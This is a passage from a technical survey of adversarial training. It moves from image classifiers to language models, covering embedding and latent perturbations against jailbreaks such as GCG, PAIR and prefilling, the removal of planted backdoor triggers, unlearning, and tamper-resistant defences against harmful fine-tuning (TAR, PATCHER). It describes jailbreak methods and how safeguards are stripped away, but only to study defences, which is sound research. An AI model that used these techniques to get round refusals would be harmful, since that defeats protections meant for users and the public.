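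GRACE's main advantage is therefore its clean accuracy, but it is unclear how much of it comes from perturbing the weights. Chopra and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. The version with the weight perturbation but without the feature term had 72.5% clean accuracy and an adversarial score of 22.2. They don't report a version with the same image attack but unperturbed weights, which would isolate the effect of perturbing the weights. They also tested robustness with only the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack, so the full ensemble might give lower robust accuracy.

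Their curvature measurements show the same pattern. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.8 for TeCoA and 1.6 for GRACE, in the same units. TeCoA doesn't perturb the weights, so attacking the images seems to have been enough to produce most of the flattening.

### Whether the strongest models use AWP

AWP is no longer prominent among the most robust models. As of April 2026, the original AWP network ranks 30th of 38 on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, with 28.86% accuracy under AutoAttack. The highest entry whose description mentions AWP ranks 19th, with 31.20%. The top network reaches 42.67%, and its description mentions 50 million synthetic training images but not AWP. The descriptions are brief, so they may omit AWP for some models that use it.

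The strongest CIFAR-10 network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, also relied on synthetic images. It used weight averaging, which can reduce robust overfitting without an extra pass through the network.

AWP may help little when training data is plentiful, as its half-point gain with RST suggests. Similarly, S2O added 1.4 points to a CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with TRADES on the original data, but only 0.4 to one trained with a million synthetic images. Neither result comes from training on the scale of today's best models. To test whether AWP is still worthwhile at that scale, someone would have to add it to one of those runs and compare it with using the same extra 8% of compute for more data or a larger network.

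## Language models: perturbing embeddings, activations or weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD needs an input that can change gradually, like a pixel value, so it can't be applied directly to tokens. Some researchers therefore apply it to continuous values inside the model, such as the vectors that represent the tokens or the activations of a hidden layer. Others simulate changes to the model's weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

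Most of this work aims to keep models from complying with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with under attack.

### Why text needs a substitute

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table with one entry per token. The loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors, so an attacker can compute which way to move one. But a small step almost always ends at a vector that isn't any token's embedding, and the nearest embedding is usually still the original token's.

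An attacker who has to produce text must therefore swap whole tokens. The gradient gives a linear estimate of a swap's effect, but a swap changes the input too much for that estimate to be reliable, so the search has to run many candidates through the model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

Searching this way during training takes a lot of compute. R2D2, an early method, trains a model on text found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known token search. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, counted the forward and backward passes. Compared with ordinary refusal training, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes, and PGD on the embeddings needed nine times as many.

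### PGD on the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed the standard version of embedding-space training in 2024. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give its objective. Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a harmful prompt $x$, $y^-$ for a harmful response and $y^+$ for a safe one. The attacker looks for

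$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_t\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } t} \; \log p_w(y^- \mid E(x)+\delta),$$

and training minimises

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_w(y^+ \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_w(y^- \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_w(y \mid x)\right].$$

The first term makes the safe response more likely than the harmful one under attack. The second uses ordinary prompts and answers to keep the model useful, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

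The inner search is PGD, with each token's perturbation projected onto an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$, so the total perturbation to a prompt of $n$ tokens can have an L2 norm of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. The attack steers the model towards a chosen harmful response, whereas most attacks on image classifiers succeed with any wrong label.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared embedding-space training with R2D2 on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the success rates of attacks that neither method had fully covered in training.

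| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG token search | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| AutoPrompt, another token search | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, rewriting by another model | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Many-shot prompts combined with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

R2D2 did slightly better against token searches, which resemble the attack it trains against, and embedding-space training did better against the other attacks. The differences are small, but R2D2 used over 700 times as much computation.

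The absolute rates depend heavily on which automatic grader classifies the answers as harmful or harmless. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the embedding-trained model was 17.7% instead of 3.0%, though most comparisons between methods were similar.

### PGD on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. In a transformer, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Split the model into the early layers $f$, which turn the input into these vectors, and the later layers $g$, which turn them into predictions. The objective is

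$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training on activations works like PGD training, except that it adds $\delta_i$ to a layer's activations instead of to the input $x_i$. Each example still has its own perturbation, so this is closer to perturbing inputs than to perturbing weights. If all tokens in all examples shared one $\delta$, adding it would be the same as changing the layer's bias, which is a weight perturbation.

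In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed hidden layers to fix failures whose triggers the developer doesn't know, not because they expected a real attacker to reach those layers. A backdoor, for example, may respond only to a strange phrase that no search of the inputs will find. A perturbation in a hidden layer might produce the same internal state without the phrase, and training could then remove the behaviour. The search for perturbations can also reach states that no real input produces, so some of the training may address failures that could never happen.

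In one study, researchers planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then fine-tuned each on clean data with adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the two kinds of text model, the adversarial training baseline perturbed the embeddings.

- The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 attacks that none of the methods had trained on. Its improvement in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater than that of adversarial training on pixels. Most checkpoints from pixel-space training were less robust to these attacks than before.
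- The text classifier detected descriptions of people being injured. Perturbing layer 3 of 24 improved the same measure by only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings, both for adversarial examples written by people and for backdoors.
- The text generator was Llama 2, perturbed at layer 4 of 32. On one dataset, latent training was better at removing backdoors and the methods were about equal at forgetting harmful text. On the other, latent training was better at forgetting harmful text, but embedding-space training was better at removing backdoors.

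In some runs on the text generator, all three methods strengthened a backdoor instead of removing it. Casper and colleagues also tried several layers and kept one that gave high clean and robust performance. Embedding-space training involves no choice of layer, so part of a 1% lead could come from the extra tuning.

### Steering the activations towards a known failure

Casper and colleagues' attack only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a targeted attack, which looks for activations that produce a particular bad behaviour. For jailbreaks, the attacker minimises

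$$-\log p(y^-) - \log\big(1-p(y^+)\big),$$

and the model trains on the same loss with the two responses exchanged. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, at four layers spread through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own L2 budget. They also trained on harmless conversations, or penalised changes to the model's predictions on them, to limit side effects.

On Llama 2, adding this attack to embedding-space training gave the best average robustness of the methods tested. On Llama 3, which has eight billion weights, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after refusal training with both kinds of perturbation. For PAIR, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with both perturbations. The Llama 3 experiment didn't include a model trained with only one kind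 of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the hidden layers contributed.

An untargeted attack worked about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling.

The clearest gains came in removing backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a secret trigger that unlocked harmful answers. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, and rated the answers with a reward model that gives safe answers higher scores. With the trigger present, one model scored −10.1 before fine-tuning, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after DPO with perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Neither training method used the trigger. Adding the perturbations lowered MMLU accuracy by at most one percentage point in nine of ten comparisons,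 and by 2.3 points in the other.

They also tried to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and tested it with multiple-choice biology questions on which guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 62.5%, one unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations lowered it to 26.9%. Brief retraining on two examples raised the scores to 63.0% without latent perturbations and 55.4% with them. Averaged over their experiments, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without the perturbations and 59.9% with them. The perturbations therefore slowed relearning a little, but most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

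### What latent training does to refusal

Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions. They recorded how Llama 2's activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions, and calculated how much of the variance in these differences lay along the main directions.

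The first two directions explained about 74% of the variance after latent training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training, so latent training had concentrated refusal. It also made the model more resistant to manipulation of its activations using directions from other models, but less resistant when the direction came from its own activations. These results come from one model and the untargeted version of the method.

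### Cheaper versions

Latent training avoids the token search but still runs PGD through a large model for every batch. In He, Lin and colleagues' *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. To reduce the computation, they freeze the model and train only a small low-rank correction to its activations, and they run the attack on a copy of the model without the least important quarter of the feed-forward neurons.

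The tested language models classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives GCG's success rate against each model and the computation per training step for the largest model.

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Trillion operations per step, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 35% | 19% | 3,750 |
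| Embedding-space training | 8% | 35% | 19% | 185 |
| Latent training, all weights | 2% | 10% | 14% | 167 |
| He and colleagues' version | 15% | 26% | 33% | 140 |

The lower-compute version used 29.6% less computation per step on average than full latent training, and the number of weights it trained was at most 0.02% of the model's total. But it was clearly less robust. The Qwen model failed against random suffixes 38% of the time, compared with 6% after full latent training.

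Latent training beat embedding-space training on all three models, but it updated every weight, while embedding-space training updated at most 1% of them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the deeper perturbation from the effect of training more weights.

On the Pythia model, GCG's success rate was 61% when the correction covered only the last token, because information from the other attacked tokens still reached the output. The rate was 26% when the correction covered the last 20 tokens. Removing half the neurons from the copy instead of a quarter raised the success rate from 33% to 89%. With half removed, the perturbations that PGD found on the copy had little effect on the full model.

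### From a perturbed vector to a typed prompt

A continuous perturbation may not correspond to any text a person could type. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a test that matches each perturbed embedding to the closest token in the vocabulary. The perturbations changed the embeddings substantially, but the closest tokens stayed the same, so the attacked prompt converted back to the original text.

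The training attack also misses many inputs that someone can type, because replacing one token with another can move an embedding much farther than $\epsilon$, and a suffix adds tokens that the original prompt didn't have. Many of the inputs it does cover are ones nobody can type. With images, the training attack and the test attack normally search the same set.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason why embedding-space training can help anyway. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. An embedding matrix $W^E$ multiplies each input, so changing an input by $d$ moves its embedding by $W^E d$. This movement has length at most $\sigma_{\max}\|d\|_2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$, the matrix's largest singular value, is the most it can stretch any vector. An embedding budget of $\epsilon$ therefore covers every input change of length up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$.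 They prove a bound on the model's error under attack that falls as the embedding budget grows and is lower for embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small.

They used this to add a penalty on the variance of the singular values. In tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. But the theory treats inputs as continuous vectors, so it doesn't address the jump from one token to another, which is the main difference between text and images.

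The experimental evidence is divided. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) states that embedding attacks considerably improve robustness to text attacks with a tiny fraction of the computation, which agrees with Sheshadri and colleagues' results. *SecPO* (2026) found no benefit against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model processes. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after six versions of embedding-space training, compared with 1.8% after DPO on a fixed set of injected texts. Training on the fixed texts had already stopped nearly every attack in that test, so there was little room to improve, but the perturbations made the result worse. The paper used text attacks for its remaining experiments.

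In 2025, Dékány and colleagues introduced a compromise called MixAT, which trains on embedding perturbations and some text attacks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT improves on training with embedding perturbations alone and takes about as long.

### When the attacker changes the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. This weight change is an attack, whereas SAM and AWP perturb weights as a training technique.

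A small limit on weight changes describes this attacker poorly, because they can train for as long as they can afford. Such limits have also been of limited use to defenders. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, 2025) searched for small, norm-bounded weight changes that would make a model safer against jailbreak prompts. One version was designed to make refusals more likely, and another to make harmful output less likely under the worst prompt, but both barely improved on no defence. A third version, which kept the model's activations at least a set distance from those of forbidden concepts, worked better.

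Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained directly against fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights $w$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Call the total change $v$.
2. Measure a safety loss at the tampered weights $w+v$ and compute its gradient there.
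3. Compute a second gradient at $w$, from a loss that preserves ordinary language ability and keeps the hidden activations on harmless text close to their original values.
4. Discard the copy and update $w$ with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Like SAM, TAR computes a gradient at $w+v$ and applies it at $w$. But TAR's $v$ comes from a whole training run instead of one small step, and nothing limits its length. The simulated attacker lowers its loss on harmful data, while the defender minimises a different loss, which Tamirisa and colleagues had to choose carefully.

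For hazardous knowledge, they rewarded high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many tokens. This eventually kept the simulated attacker from making progress at any point in its run. When they tried maximizing the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few fine-tuning steps, after which it quickly fell again. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

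### A gradient without Danskin's theorem

TAR treats $v$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, although $v$ depends on $w$. In PGD training, Danskin's theorem justifies the same shortcut, because the attacker maximises the very loss that the defender minimises. The theorem doesn't apply here, since the two sides have different losses. The exact gradient of the safety loss is

$$\left(I + \frac{\partial v}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(w+v),$$

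and TAR leaves out the term with $\partial v/\partial w$.

A model with a single weight shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attacker's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the distance to 3, so after 64 steps only 0.12% of the original distance remains, whatever the starting point. The exact gradient is therefore 0.12% of the one TAR would use, and no choice of starting weight protects the model. A defence can work only if the loss surface is complex enough for the starting point to affect where fine-tuning ends or how long it takes.

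### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Lower scores are better, and random guessing gives 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
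|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had removed but little of what TAR had removed. However, TAR also caused a large drop in accuracy on other subjects, averaging 10.6 percentage points, and was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning not used in its training.

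Protecting refusals was harder. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Simulating longer attacks

TAR simulates new attacks for every update, so longer attacks quickly become unaffordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, proposes a method called PATCHER that reuses them. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total weight change $v$. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps on safe responses, with the same $v$ throughout, and minimises

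$$\tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(w+v) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(w).$$

After 15 rounds, PATCHER averages 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with the 300 needed to simulate a new attack for each update.

The case for longer attacks rests on a bound on the relative error in the defender's gradient. If the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one $T_{\text{train}}$, the error is at most about

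$$\eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the attacker's and defender's gradients change, and $G$ limits the ratio of their sizes. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains however long the simulation is, because it comes from treating $v$ as a constant. In the one-weight example it is already 6.4, and an error above 1 means that the gradient may not help at all. The bound assumes a small enough learning rate, so it supports the idea without guaranteeing that it works in practice.

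The main tests of PATCHER used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 2,000-step fine-tuning attacks. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. PATCHER's simulated attacks used a separate part of the first dataset.

| Data in the fine-tuning attack | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
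| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped a lot when the attack resembled its training, but very little on the least similar dataset. It also became less effective as the attacker used more examples. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training here, although Tamirisa and colleagues had found it somewhat better on a larger model. The ranking of these defences therefore depends on the set-up.

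Simulating 50 attack steps gave little protection. The results improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Reusing each attack for longer weakened the protection. The AdvBench rate after the BeaverTails attack was 8.8% when PATCHER replaced $v$ every 200 updates, 11.0% at every 500 and 18.2% at every 1,000. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

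PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, although it never perturbs the prompts. GCG succeeded 53.5% of the time after ordinary safety training, 47.0% after latent adversarial training and 15.0% after PATCHER. For PAIR, the rates were 95.5%, 55.0% and 53.5%. Large weight changes seem to have protected somewhat against changed inputs here, but PATCHER also makes many more updates on safe responses at altered weights, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

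This kind of defence has done much worse in independent tests than in its developers' own. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 open-weight models, including versions defended with TAR and latent adversarial training, and found that current defences largely fail under broad testing. They list no model trained with PATCHER.
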